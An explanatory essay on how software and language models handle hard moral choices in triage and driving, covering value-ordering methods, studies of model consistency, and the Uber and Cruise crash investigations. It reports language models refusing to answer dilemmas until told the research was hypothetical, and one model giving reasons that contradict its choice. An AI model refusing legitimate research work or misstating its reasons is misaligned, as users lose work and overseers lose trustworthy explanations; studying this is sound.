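Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, model the case as a set of states that record whether each person is alive, has insulin and has money. If Hal has money, he can replace the insulin he took. If Carla has money, she can buy more herself, since her need is less urgent. Her life is at risk only when neither has money. Whether the two lives conflict may therefore depend on whether either of them has money, which Hal could check.

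### Why agents should sometimes break rules

Designers usually make software follow norms either by removing the forbidden actions or by giving it fixed rules. Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *When and How to Violate Norms*, argue that both methods fail in situations nobody foresaw. For example, bollards at a park entrance protect visitors from traffic, but they also block the ambulance if a visitor has a heart attack. In that case, the norm of keeping vehicles out harms the value it was meant to protect, the visitors' safety.

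One road example starts with the British rule of driving on the left. An obstruction blocks the car's lane, so a car that keeps left must either stop or hit it. The car could also break the rule by moving into the right-hand lane or mounting the pavement. If another vehicle is approaching, changing lanes is safe only if that vehicle stops, so most people would wait. If the road is clear, changing lanes lets the car progress without reducing safety, whereas mounting the pavement could injure a pedestrian. Reasoning from values such as safety and progress therefore lets the car decide when to break the rule and how.

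By the same reasoning, the car stuck behind a slow cyclist in Suryana and colleagues' study could cross the double line. For foreseeable cases, it seems better to ask the regulator for an exception first, as D'Amato and colleagues recommend, because a mistaken exception in software affects every car in the fleet. The ambulance example is stronger because nobody can ask a regulator in time.

Designers can still apply hard constraints before the value order. If the law forbids choosing by age, for example, they can first exclude every argument that relies on age.

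### What a reviewer gains

A reviewer can trace a decision back through the attacks to one fact or one ranking of values. This helps separate disputes about facts, such as whether Carla had little insulin, from disputes about the ranking, such as whether Hal should pay even if he is poor. Atkinson and colleagues built an online tool, PARMENIDES, that lets members of the public criticise a government policy by saying which step of the argument they reject.

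A reviewer can also change the order and see whether the decision changes. Atkinson and Bench-Capon do this for a British debate about speed cameras, assuming that cameras would slow drivers down and save lives:

- If the order is budget, life, freedom, compliance with speed limits, the government installs cameras.
- If freedom moves above life, the government does nothing, because cameras intrude on privacy and educating drivers costs too much.
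- If life outranks both budget and freedom, cameras and education are both acceptable. The authors prefer education because it saves lives without intruding on privacy.

They add that the order freedom, budget, life, compliance would favour education. By their own rules it would not, because budget still outranks life and the objection about cost defeats education. Bench-Capon's 2003 paper makes a similar mistake when Carla is short of insulin and life comes first. Its list of surviving arguments omits E, although E's only stated attacker is defeated. If the method's inventors can make such mistakes by hand, a project team should use software to work out which arguments survive.

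Some conclusions hold under every order of the values, as A does once everyone accepts that Carla has plenty of insulin. People with opposed values can agree on these conclusions, so a reviewer should look for them first. Checking every order is easy with two values, but five values have 120 possible orders and ten have more than 3.6 million.

### What researchers have built and tested

The theory has proofs and algorithms, but it has had little testing in real decisions. In *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, Morgan and Wyner examined 57 papers on building stakeholders' values into software. The most common limitation they found was complexity, since comparing many outcomes under many values may take too long for a system that must act in real time. They also found a lack of realistic test cases.

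Morgan and Wyner distinguish systems that represent values explicitly from systems whose designers only intend them to behave well. One program for allocating school places was designed to improve equality, but it contains only facts such as a pupil's grades or disability, so a reviewer has no ranking of values to inspect.

One of the closer tests used the Ultimatum Game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other can refuse, leaving both with nothing. Atkinson and Bench-Capon gave simulated players value orders to match cooperative, trading and solitary ways of life. Their offers and refusals came very close to those researchers had observed in 15 small societies. This is evidence that value orders can describe how people choose, but it doesn't show that the choices are right.

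### Value-aligned domains for traffic

Rakow, Collenette and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Value-Aligned Traffic Agents through Conflict Sensitivity*, propose adding values to a car's operational design domain. A *value-aligned operational design domain* specifies which goals the car may sacrifice for others, and when it must pass the choice to someone else. Their motorway example works like this:

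- The car may enter the domain if it doesn't plan to leave the motorway within 60 seconds.
- Inside the domain, it may trade off lower emissions, a shorter journey and smoother traffic.
- The driver accepts a journey up to 20% longer. If the car is 85% confident that it will exceed this limit, it asks the driver what to do.
- If it is 70% confident that it must leave the motorway within 30 seconds, it hands over control.

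These limits are easy to audit, but the example doesn't rank the three goals. Rakow and colleagues treat the goals as incomparable, like patients B and C in the small-improvement argument, and leave the trade-off to the car's assessment of the situation. They also say it is still an open question what following a value priority involves in practice. One suggestion is to require the car to put the environment ahead of efficiency for more than half the distance it drives, which an auditor could check from its logs.

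Handing over control doesn't help in an emergency. AIhub's *Designing value-aligned autonomous vehicles* (2025), an article by the same team, describes a dog running into the road. The car can swerve towards an oncoming car that might make room, hit a roadside barrier or hit the dog. According to the article, the first two options risk only material damage, which seems optimistic, since either crash could injure the people inside. Rakow and colleagues would have the car prepare a fallback manoeuvre in case no instruction arrives in time. In the dog example there is no time for an instruction, so the car would carry out the fallback, and designers have to choose it in advance.

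Searching for value conflicts during design is a more immediately useful part of the proposal. Developers could simulate a car programmed to give little weight to cyclists' comfort, find legal but intimidating manoeuvres, and show them to cyclists. The cyclists might point out problems the developers had missed, such as noise or splashing water. The developers could then improve the car's sensing, ban close overtaking or accept longer journeys. The paper reports no working system or trial.

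### A care robot and a refused dose

In *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) have people resolve conflicts between values before the system encounters them. In their hypothetical case, a care robot reminds someone to take a medicine and the person refuses. Respect for autonomy favours accepting the refusal, while preventing harm favours giving the medicine.

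The team maps the decision on a *decision ladder*, a diagram that psychologists use to break a decision into steps. One side leads up from the first alert to an assessment of the situation, and the other leads down from the chosen goal to the actions that carry it out. The robot handles the routine steps on both sides. At the top, where the goals conflict, doctors, carers and patients decide which comes first. Developers then turn that choice into rules of the form "when A then B unless C":

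| Medicine refused | Condition | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Critical, such as an asthma inhaler | High urgency | Gives it and calls for support immediately |
| Critical, such as an antibiotic | Moderate or low urgency | Waits two hours, then gives it and calls for support |
| Not critical, such as a vitamin | Fewer than 10 refusals in a row | Does not give it, and counts the refusal |
| Not critical | 10 refusals in a row | Calls for support and restarts the count |

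The published code doesn't match the second row. It delays the dose only when urgency is low, so a person who refuses a moderately urgent medicine gets it within one minute instead of after two hours. A reviewer who read only the English rules would miss this.

The first rule also needs to be checked against the law. In England, a competent adult may refuse even life-saving treatment, so a hard constraint should probably stop the robot from giving medicine against such a refusal but still let it call for help. Townsend and colleagues wrote the rules to illustrate the method. They have not yet collected the views of doctors, carers or patients, and they report no trial with a robot.

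### Where a value order runs out

Every version of the method needs someone to supply the order of values. Bench-Capon and Modgil suggest inferring it from court decisions and from stories that teach a moral. But several orders may fit the same court decisions, and stories disagree. The ant in the fable puts justice first and lets the idle grasshopper starve, while the father of the prodigal son puts mercy first. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021), in *Taking Principles Seriously*, add that facts about what people value can't by themselves establish what they ought to value. Bench-Capon and Modgil do offer a minimum standard that nobody may rank their own lesser values above other people's more important ones, so the ant may not put its pleasure above the grasshopper's life.

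An order of values that suits one case may be wrong for the next. Townsend's robot needs two orders, because preventing harm comes first for an inhaler and autonomy comes first for a vitamin. Bench-Capon and Modgil leave to future work how to apply an order to situations unlike those it came from.

The most serious limit for unavoidable-harm decisions is that ranking values, like lexical ordering, ignores how much of each value is at stake. Suppose that Hal will certainly die without the insulin, but if he takes it, Carla has a 1% chance of dying. Both arguments appeal to life, so F still defeats A for an audience that puts life first, and Hal must die to spare Carla a small risk. In the speed-camera debate, if an audience ranks budget above life, any cost that counts as an objection defeats the argument for education, however many lives education would save.

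The same gap appears in the opening example of the cyclist and the motorcyclist. One argument supports braking because swerving endangers the motorcyclist, and the other supports swerving because braking endangers the cyclist. Both arguments serve safety and each attacks the other, so ranking safety against other values cannot break the tie. Bench-Capon regards such a loop as a sign of flawed reasoning, but here it accurately reflects a situation in which either action endangers someone.

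Designers could split safety into separate values and rank the safety of uninvolved people above that of people who caused the danger. The car would then brake, because the motorcyclist did nothing wrong. But it would brake even if swerving would only slightly endanger the motorcyclist and braking would almost certainly kill the cyclist.

Bench-Capon and Modgil mention calculating expected values when outcomes are uncertain, and this brings back numerical weights. A team could combine the two methods, using arguments to decide which reasons may count and weights to compare harms. For the cyclist and the motorcyclist, the record would show that both arguments appealed to safety, and that the car swerved because the risk of serious injury was 15% if it swerved and 20% if it didn't.

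## Asking language models to decide hard cases

A value order can rank only arguments that someone has written down, and an allocation score can use only facts that have a field on the form. A language model can also read a doctor's free-text notes, such as a remark that a patient's breathing improved overnight, and can give reasons in plain language. This makes it attractive for cases that a formula's designers didn't foresee.

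A language model could advise staff, rank patients or control a vehicle. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, 2026) reports that models already help with clinical notes, diagnosis and treatment recommendations, and that a growing number of patients consult them directly. Published work on using models to rank patients for scarce treatment is still limited to experiments. Researchers are also trying language models in driving software, but the driving studies below used only written dilemmas. A model that reasons for several seconds before answering would be too slow for a planner that compares paths many times a second.

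### Matching the average human answer

Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, tested 75 model configurations on crash dilemmas from the Moral Machine, counting a model twice if it was tested with extended reasoning both on and off. The models ranged from 0.27 billion to about 1,000 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). Each standard configuration judged 10,000 dilemmas, and each configuration with extended reasoning judged 5,000.

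For each of nine factors, such as age or the number of people, Takemoto calculated how much the factor changes the chance that the model spares someone. If a model spares the young in 70% of cases and the elderly in 30%, the effect of age is 0.4. The distance from human preferences combines all nine differences:

D = √( Σ (model's effect − human effect)² )

Larger models were closer to the human average, with the distance D proportional to model size to the power −0.10. A model ten times larger is about 21% closer, and halving the distance takes a model about 1,000 times larger. Size explained half of the variation between configurations.

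The formula treats every departure from the human average alike. Suppose people's effects are 0.5 for age and 0.5 for the number of lives. A model that matches people on numbers but ignores age has a distance of 0.5, and so does one that matches them on age but ignores how many die. German law requires cars to ignore age, as the first model does, whereas the second model would alarm almost everyone. The human average also favours people of high status and healthy weight, so a model that ignored status and weight would score worse than one that copied these preferences.

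It also matters whose average the model matches. The Moral Machine's data come mostly from Western countries. *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* (Dolan, 2026) describes a separate study in which models overestimated the moral concerns of Western nations and underestimated those of others. A small D is therefore evidence that a model resembles a particular group of respondents. Showing that the model judges well requires a separate argument about which preferences should count.

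### Following a stated order of priorities

A model that reliably follows a hospital's approved order of priorities doesn't need to share the public's average preferences. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving 90 dilemmas to ten models with roughly 4 to 26 billion parameters, with and without a ranked list of rules. The dilemmas covered trolleys, medicine, scarce resources, animals, robots and conflicts between people. One list put reducing harm to humans first, then animals, then robots. Another put avoiding direct physical harm to a person above reducing the total number harmed.

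Without a list, nine of the ten models behaved most like the second one. The researchers then checked whether each model's usual choice was the one that the list required:

| Result | Share of cases, lowest to highest model |
|---|---|
| Required choice even without the list | 24.2–27.7% |
| Required choice only with the list | 47.0–60.0% |
| Wrong choice even with the list | 14.0–27.4% |

Models made the wrong choice despite instructions in an average of 31% of medical cases. The average score for following the rules rose by only 0.013 to 0.050 on a scale from 0 to 1, although the middle row looks encouraging. Many of the corrected choices probably involved low-ranked rules, which have little effect on the score.

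The models' choices depended heavily on how the harm came about. All ten chose to pull a lever that would kill one person and save five in over 90% of runs. When saving the five meant pushing someone, nine of the ten did nothing in more than half of their runs, even if the list required the push. Most models also refused to kill a healthy patient for organs. A hospital would want that refusal whatever the instructions were, so some of the "wrong" choices reflect a useful constraint. But nobody chose where this constraint applies, and it could also affect ordinary triage. Hard constraints are easier to inspect if they are implemented outside the model.

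The model gpt-oss-20b refused to answer 19.0% of prompts. Singh and colleagues counted a refusal as choosing whatever would happen if nobody acted. That is the right rule for a car, which keeps moving when its software gives no answer. In an advisory tool, a refusal returns the case to staff, which may be acceptable if they have time to deal with it. CORDA left out the largest models, so its failure rates may overstate how often the best current models fail.

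### Training a model on chosen values

Training can change a model's priorities more deeply than a prompt. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned (further trained) OpenAI's GPT-4o on a small set of examples from economic games such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. They trained a "rational" version to maximise its own payoff, and a "moral" version to also consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way.

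The team then asked each version about a self-driving car that could kill either its two passengers or 20 pedestrians. Each version answered 200 times, and the comparison figures come from an earlier survey of 182 people. All answers are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Question | GPT-4o | "Rational" | "Moral" | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is saving more lives appropriate, with a family member aboard? | 96 | 100 | 94 | 60 |
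| Would you buy the car that saves more lives, with a family member aboard? | 66 | 20 | 66 | 27 |
| The same, with a co-worker aboard? | 71 | 88 | 67 | 37 |
| Would you buy the car that protects passengers, with a family member aboard? | 14 | 0 | 7 | 46 |

Training on games about money changed answers about crashes. Lu and colleagues interpret the rational version's drop from 88 to 20 as self-interest, since a relative's life is now at stake. But a self-interested buyer should want the car that protects its passengers, and this version rated that car at 0. The average of 20 is also misleading. The answers had a standard deviation of 40.1, which is possible only if 40 of the 200 answers were 100 and the other 160 were 0, so an owner who asked once could get either extreme.

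GPT-4o often refused to discuss these dilemmas at first, so the team added an instruction saying that the research was hypothetical. If a hospital or carmaker tests a model this way, the product may behave differently without the instruction.

### Who gets the kidney

Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Kidney?*, compared models such as GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 with people who had answered the same questions. In one experiment, each model made 14 choices between two patients who differed in age, drinking and number of dependants, and repeated the set 60 times. People went against the majority choice in 17.3% of answers, while the models did so in 0.2% to 6.2%. A hospital that consulted one of these models might not learn that many people would have chosen the other patient.

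Another experiment used the eight patient types from the kidney-exchange survey of 289 people. The models agreed with people about the top two types and the bottom two but often weighed the features differently. Four models behaved as if they had a lexical ordering, in which one feature takes priority over all the others, though nobody had asked for one. Both DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking habits or health, while Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker.

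The researchers also fine-tuned four smaller models on 30 choices from each of 132 people and tested them on ten more choices per person. The best model, Qwen-3-14B, improved from 58.0% to 76.7% correct predictions. A decision tree, a much simpler program that sorts cases by a series of questions, reached 77.6%. When three numbers describe each patient, the decision tree is at least as accurate as the language model, and hospital staff can read its rules. The language model might do better with free-text notes, which this experiment didn't include.

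### Whether models ever call it a tie

When Dickerson and colleagues added the option to flip a coin, the models rarely chose it, while people chose it much more often. Fine-tuning made the models flip more often, but more than 60% of their flips were in cases where the person had made a choice, and they missed over 75% of the cases where the person had flipped.

A year later, Hosseini and colleagues found nearly the opposite. They tested 12 models in 19 configurations on which of two patients should get a kidney, when the patients differed only in whether their own behaviour, such as smoking or heavy drinking, might have contributed to their illness. Models and people gave almost the same ratings for how responsible patients were for the behaviour (4.43 and 4.42 out of 5). But 67.6% of people gave the kidney to the patient without the harmful habit, compared with 9.4% of answers from configurations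 with extended reasoning and 24.7% from the rest. Most configurations nearly always chose to allocate the kidney at random.

Newer models aren't necessarily more hesitant. The patients in the 2025 study differed in age and dependants, which models were willing to consider, while those in the 2026 study differed only in something the models declined to act on. The models rated the unfairness of using it at 5.6 out of 7, compared with 3.9 for people. Replacing "decide randomly" with "flip a coin" or "leave it to chance" made no real difference.

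A model that chooses at random between two patients may be treating them as exactly equal, treating them as hard to compare, or applying a lottery rule. To narrow this down, a tester can borrow from the small-improvement argument and give one patient an extra week of expected life. If the model then always picks that patient, it had been treating the two as exactly equal. If it still chooses at random, it is either treating them as hard to compare or applying a lottery rule, and its explanation may show which.

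Some models' answers acknowledge that a case is difficult. In *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?*, GPT-4o gave no clear yes or no in 26.1% of 1,000 answers about the trolley problem, often citing the complexity of the choice. The reasoning model o1-mini did so in 0.7% and recommended pulling the lever in 99.2%, so staff who saw only its answers would not have guessed that people are famously divided on the problem.

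### Whether the answer survives rewording

A model that approves of giving a ventilator to a patient should oppose withholding it from that patient. Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder tested this kind of consistency in *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making*, which compared models with 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* that the four models (GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1) favoured inaction more than people did. Unlike people, they also leaned towards answering "no", so rephrasing a question could reverse their advice.

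The order and labels of the options also affect models' answers. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that replacing "Case 1" and "Case 2" with "(A)" and "(B)" could change a model's answers, and concluded that earlier findings about models' moral judgements cannot be upheld. Their criticism also applies to Takemoto's measurements. Every configuration received identical prompts, so part of each model's distance from people could come from the prompt format.

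The most thorough test of recent models is Huang (2026), *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, which collected 1.35 million answers to 20 dilemmas from ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models in 23 configurations. Huang compared how often a model backs a course of action when backing it means answering "yes" and when backing it means answering "no". The difference between the two rates is 0 for a consistent model and can reach −1 or 1.

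Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning scored −0.91. A model would get that score if it backed the same action in 4% of answers to one question and 95% of answers to the other. The word "no" accounted for −0.70 and the printed order of the options for the other −0.21. GPT-5.6-Luna scored only −0.08 with its reasoning off, but when Huang used neutral labels and balanced their order, it showed a bias of 0.42 towards whichever answer affirmed the question. Testers who only swap "approve" and "oppose" will miss this kind of bias.

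Huang also found a way to remove the bias that comes from the answer format. The models stated their decisions in their own words, and a second model recorded which course they had chosen. Two families of recording models agreed on 99.3% of the answers and never recorded opposite choices. Huang kept the text of each story fixed, so the results don't show whether a decision would stay the same if the case notes changed.

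There is less evidence from languages other than English. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models already a generation old were biased towards answering "no" in several languages, which shows the bias isn't limited to English. A hospital with patients' notes in two languages would still have to check whether the same case gets the same advice in both.

### Whether stated reasons predict choices

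In one CORDA dilemma, a model instructed to put human safety first could push a maintenance worker off a ledge to save four prototype robots from a fire. Command-R 7B chose to push the worker. The reasons in its response were that minimising harm to humans was the highest priority and that the robots could help in future rescues, but the first reason supports sparing the worker.

Hosseini and colleagues found a closer link between reasons and choices. They read the reasoning of models that held a patient highly responsible but still chose at random. In the large majority of cases, the model noted the patient's responsibility, then set it aside for the sake of fairness. Even so, a principle inferred from one case may fail in the next. Claude Haiku without extended reasoning left kidney and lung treatment to chance every time, but gave hip replacements to the non-smoker in 85% of trials. The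 principle that behaviour counts if it affects recovery would have predicted the hip results better than the principle that behaviour never counts, because the hip scenario said that smoking complicates recovery from surgery.

Reviewers can also test whether advice fits the model's own estimates. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* (2026) does this for emergency triage by asking, in separate conversations, how likely a patient is to need emergency care and what the patient should do. If missing an emergency is r times as bad as an unnecessary referral, the model should refer the patient when the probability p satisfies

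p > 1 / (1 + r)

If missing an emergency is nine times as bad as sending a patient for unnecessary care (r = 9), the model should advise seeking care when the chance of an emergency is above 10%. A model that estimates a 20% chance but advises the patient to stay at home is acting as if r were below 4. The study used one prompt without priorities and seven that stated in plain language how much worse one error was than the other. A hospital could use the same method to find the value of r implied by a model's advice.

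### DARPA's In the Moment programme

The US defence research agency DARPA has tried to match algorithms to particular people instead of the public average. *DARPA's In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes the programme's aim of building battlefield triage software that shares key decision-making attributes with trusted humans. An alignment score measures how closely the software matches them.

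*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (2024) steered small models towards or away from attributes such as risk aversion. In one scenario, six casualties arrive at a field hospital, too many for one person to treat. That person could treat three and delegate the other three to a less experienced soldier. *ALIGN* (2025) describes a choice between treating an injured thief and a less badly injured person who tried to stop the theft. An unsteered model chose to treat the thief first because the thief's injuries were more severe. When prompted to give weight to moral desert, it chose to treat the other person first.

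When DARPA (2023) announced the teams, it planned a first phase on triage in small military units and a second on mass casualties. Kitware, one of the contractors, says in *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) that the second phase instead extends the work to cybersecurity. McVay's slides, *Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, present results under the heading "Alignment Predicts Trust".

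If people do trust software that decides as they would, that trust could help a medic accept its advice under pressure, but it isn't evidence that the advice is right. Someone who thinks thieves deserve less care might trust the steered model more, though none of the triage protocols described earlier takes wrongdoing into account. In *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas*, Xu, Zhu and Yan tested nine models on dilemmas involving protected attributes and found significant biases. A user who shared those biases might also trust those models.

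### What larger models and more reasoning improve

Many of these faults shrink with better models and methods, which is a reason for optimism. In Takemoto's tests, larger models were closer to the human average and less variable. Extended reasoning also reduced the distance from the human average, except in the very largest models. According to the fitted coefficients, the reduction was about 30% for a model with 1 billion parameters and 9% for one with 100 billion. In Huang's tests, extended reasoning moved Claude Sonnet 4.5's score from −0.91 to about −0.2, and Claude Opus 5's biases were all small at maximum reasoning. Every model in CORDA followed the rules at least slightly better when the prompt included them.

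Reasoning doesn't always help. At maximum effort, Claude Sonnet 4.6 largely stopped favouring options because of their position but kept its bias about answer words. At low effort, Claude Sonnet 5 produced no reasoning in 99.1% of calls, so a buyer who pays for a "reasoning" setting should check that the model uses it. Reasoning moved Takemoto's models closer to people's choices but moved Hosseini's further from people's choices about who should get a kidney. Which result is better depends on whether patients should lose priority for their past behaviour, and neither experiment can settle that.

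Ordinary chatbot training may also cause some of these problems. Cheung and colleagues found strong biases towards inaction and "no" in the chatbot version of Llama 3.1, but not in the version without that training. If the same is true of other models, developers could reduce these biases by changing how they train chatbots, without waiting for larger models.

### An illustrative test for one use

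Suppose a hospital wants a model to advise a triage officer on which of two patients should get a ventilator. The numbers below are illustrative and are not an established standard.

1. Draw 60 pairs of patients at random from past records. Add 20 pairs that the hospital's protocol clearly decides.
2. Write 24 variants of each pair by combining two orders of the patients, two questions (who should get the ventilator, and who should go without), three wordings of the notes and two languages.
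3. Run each variant five times in a fresh conversation, which gives 9,600 answers. Let the model answer in its own words, have a second model record each answer as one patient, the other, a tie or a refusal, and check a sample by hand.
4. Take the most common of the five answers for each variant. A pair fails if two or more of its 24 variants differ from the majority. Reject the tool if any of the 60 random pairs fails, or if it gets any of the 20 clear pairs wrong.
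5. Change one fact in each random pair. In half of them, change something that should matter, such as the chance of survival, and in the other half something that must not, such as ethnic group. Ask two staff members to predict the new answer from the model's earlier explanation, and require each to be right at least 90% of the time. No answer may change because of a forbidden fact.
6. Repeat the test whenever the model or its instructions change.

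If none of the 60 random pairs fails, the hospital can be about 95% confident that the true failure rate is below 5%. Running each variant 50 times instead of five would hardly lower that bound, because it depends on the number of pairs. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 pairs without a failure. The hospital also needs the 20 clear pairs to catch a model that calls every pair a tie, since such a model would be perfectly consistent but useless to the triage officer.

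## Finding what the system's limited view leaves out

A model that gives the same advice however staff word the question can still be wrong if the case notes omit something important. Every automated system works with a *limited context*, meaning what it can sense, what people have told it and what its designers allow it to consider. A missing fact may change which value should take priority.

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving gave examples of problems with its own rule that cars should damage property rather than injure people. A car might steer into a parked vehicle to spare a pedestrian, but if that vehicle is a road tanker, the spill could endanger many more people. A crash could also cut off a big city's electricity. The commission accepted that a car can't consistently minimise injuries unless it estimates how many injuries the property damage will cause.

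Priorities in care can also change with the situation. Victor and Bélisle-Pipon, in *Medical AI, Categories of Value Conflict, and Conflict Bypasses*, discuss a device that helps people with dementia find their way through a city. The device can put the user's freedom to wander first on a quiet footpath with little risk, but doing so beside a four-lane road could get the user killed.

### Whether a reason can change direction

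In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, the British philosopher Jonathan Dancy defends the holism of reasons, the view that a fact favouring an action in one case may count against it in another, or not count at all. If something looks red, that is normally a reason to believe it is red, but for someone who has taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, it is a reason to believe the thing is blue. Similarly, the fact that swerving would mean hitting a parked vehicle favours swerving if the vehicle is an empty car and counts against it if it is a loaded tanker. Dancy's wider position, *particularism*, is that sound moral judgement doesn't depend on having a stock of principles.

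Generalists, who think a consideration must always count in the same direction, reply that a fuller principle covers both cases. "Endanger people as little as possible" favours hitting the empty car and avoiding the tanker, and danger to people counts against an option each time.

For the tanker, the generalists seem to be right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) distinguishes standards, which explain why an action is right, from guides, which help people decide what to do. "Buy low and sell high" explains success in the stock market, but "have a diversified portfolio" is more useful advice. The German rule about property is a guide. A designer who also writes down the standard behind it can look for cases where the two conflict.

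Generalists who keep adding conditions might say that a promise is a reason to act unless the person was forced to make it or promised to do something immoral. Dancy objects that the absence of force is not itself a reason to keep a promise. It only allows the promise to count as a reason. The list of such conditions also has no obvious end.

Generalists answer that the conditions may still be regular enough to write down. Software designers have to hope so, because they can program only conditions that someone has stated or that a system can learn from data. But they can still follow Dancy's advice to check whether a feature that mattered in one case matters in the next, without assuming that it will matter in the same way.

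### Four things a system can miss

| What is missing | On the road | In a hospital |
|---|---|---|
| A fact the system can't sense or find in its records | Whether a pedestrian who runs into the road is escaping from someone | Whether a patient missed appointments for lack of transport |
| A fact its designers excluded | What a truck is carrying | A lifelong speech disability that lowers a coma score |
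| An effect beyond its planning horizon | A second crash after the car has stopped | Survival beyond the five years that the UK liver score counts |
| An effect of repeating one rule many times | A fleet of robotaxis all asking for remote help during a power failure | Fewer lungs for patients with blood type O |

Geisslinger and colleagues take the example of the chased pedestrian from the philosopher Antti Kauppinen. Suppose that braking leaves the runner with a 10% chance of serious injury, while steering into an empty parked van gives the car's occupant a 6% chance. If the planner gives the runner's risk half weight because running out breaks a traffic rule, it compares 5 with 6 and brakes. If it had information about the chase and gave the risk full weight, it would compare 10 with 6 and steer into the van. A camera might show a second person running behind, but not whether that person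 is an attacker or a friend. The team never lets responsibility cancel someone's risk completely, which limits the damage from a wrong guess, but half weight is enough to change the choice here.

The same planner's harm model leaves out property damage and cargo, so it treats a petrol tanker the same as a milk tanker of equal weight.

The *planning horizon* is how far ahead the planner calculates. Suppose the horizon is three seconds, and a swerve would leave the car stopped across a lane, where a truck would hit it after five seconds. The crash with the truck would not affect the planner's choice.

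Roff cites the legal scholar Barbara Fried, who observed that trolley cases usually leave out what would happen if the same principle settled many cases. One car that takes a side street to avoid a difficult junction bothers nobody. If a thousand cars a day do the same, they may create a new danger outside a school on that street, which nobody could detect by looking at any single trip.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

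On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The timeline in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) shows how the software classified her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
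|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 to 3.9 | Vehicle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown object | Alternating between the same two paths |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle | Standing still, then moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
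| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's way |

The system reported no sensor failures. But whenever the classification changed, the software stopped using Herzberg's earlier positions, which would have shown that she was crossing the road. The software was also not designed to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Judging by the logged speeds, the car was about 50 metres away when the software first classified her as a bicycle. Even within the software's braking limits, the car needed only about 42 metres to stop.

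When the software finally recognised an emergency, it held back the brakes for one second, a delay Uber had added because it worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. By then the car could no longer avoid the pedestrian within its braking limits, so it sounded an alarm and planned only a gradual slowdown. Its designers had not programmed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car hit her at about 63 km/h.

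The NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road, and that Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks contributed. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes and to brake hard even when it can't prevent a collision. Uber said the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact (Fortune, 2019).

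### Cruise in San Francisco, 2023

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, commissioned a law firm and an engineering consultancy to examine a crash on 2 October 2023. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines their findings into one timeline.

A woman crossing against the signal had stopped in the lane beside the robotaxi's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The robotaxi's software predicted paths for her and a human-driven car that were consistent with the two colliding, but it didn't account for that possibility. The other car hit her, and she ended up in front of the robotaxi, which struck her at 30 km/h, ran over her and stopped.

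About a twentieth of a second later, the car started moving again to pull over. Its software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, and the car dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h.

Leaving the traffic lane after a crash usually protects people from a second collision, but it injures anyone under the car. In the Cruise robotaxi's case, it would have achieved little anyway. The car was already in the lane next to the kerb but failed to recognise this, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*.

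As in Tempe, the sensors had recorded important evidence. A side camera showed the woman's legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never classified them. The car stopped when it detected that a wheel was slipping, but it did not identify the cause. If it had not detected the slip, it might have dragged her up to 30 metres.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles. Its filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, describes a subsystem that detects a collision and chooses between pulling over and staying put. Cruise said the subsystem could make the wrong choice after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

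Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff before moving after a collision. Cruise's staff connected within five seconds, but the car was already dragging the woman. Waiting blocks traffic, and Koopman suggests that criticism of stranded robotaxis may have influenced Cruise's design. The Santa Monica Daily Press reports that after a Waymo car hit a child near a school in January 2026, a remote worker called 911 and later directed the car to the kerb. The child had minor injuries.

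### School buses in Austin, 2025–26

Texas law requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading pupils. A child may step out from behind the bus, where neither a driver nor a sensor can see them, so its flashing lights and stop arms warn of the danger.

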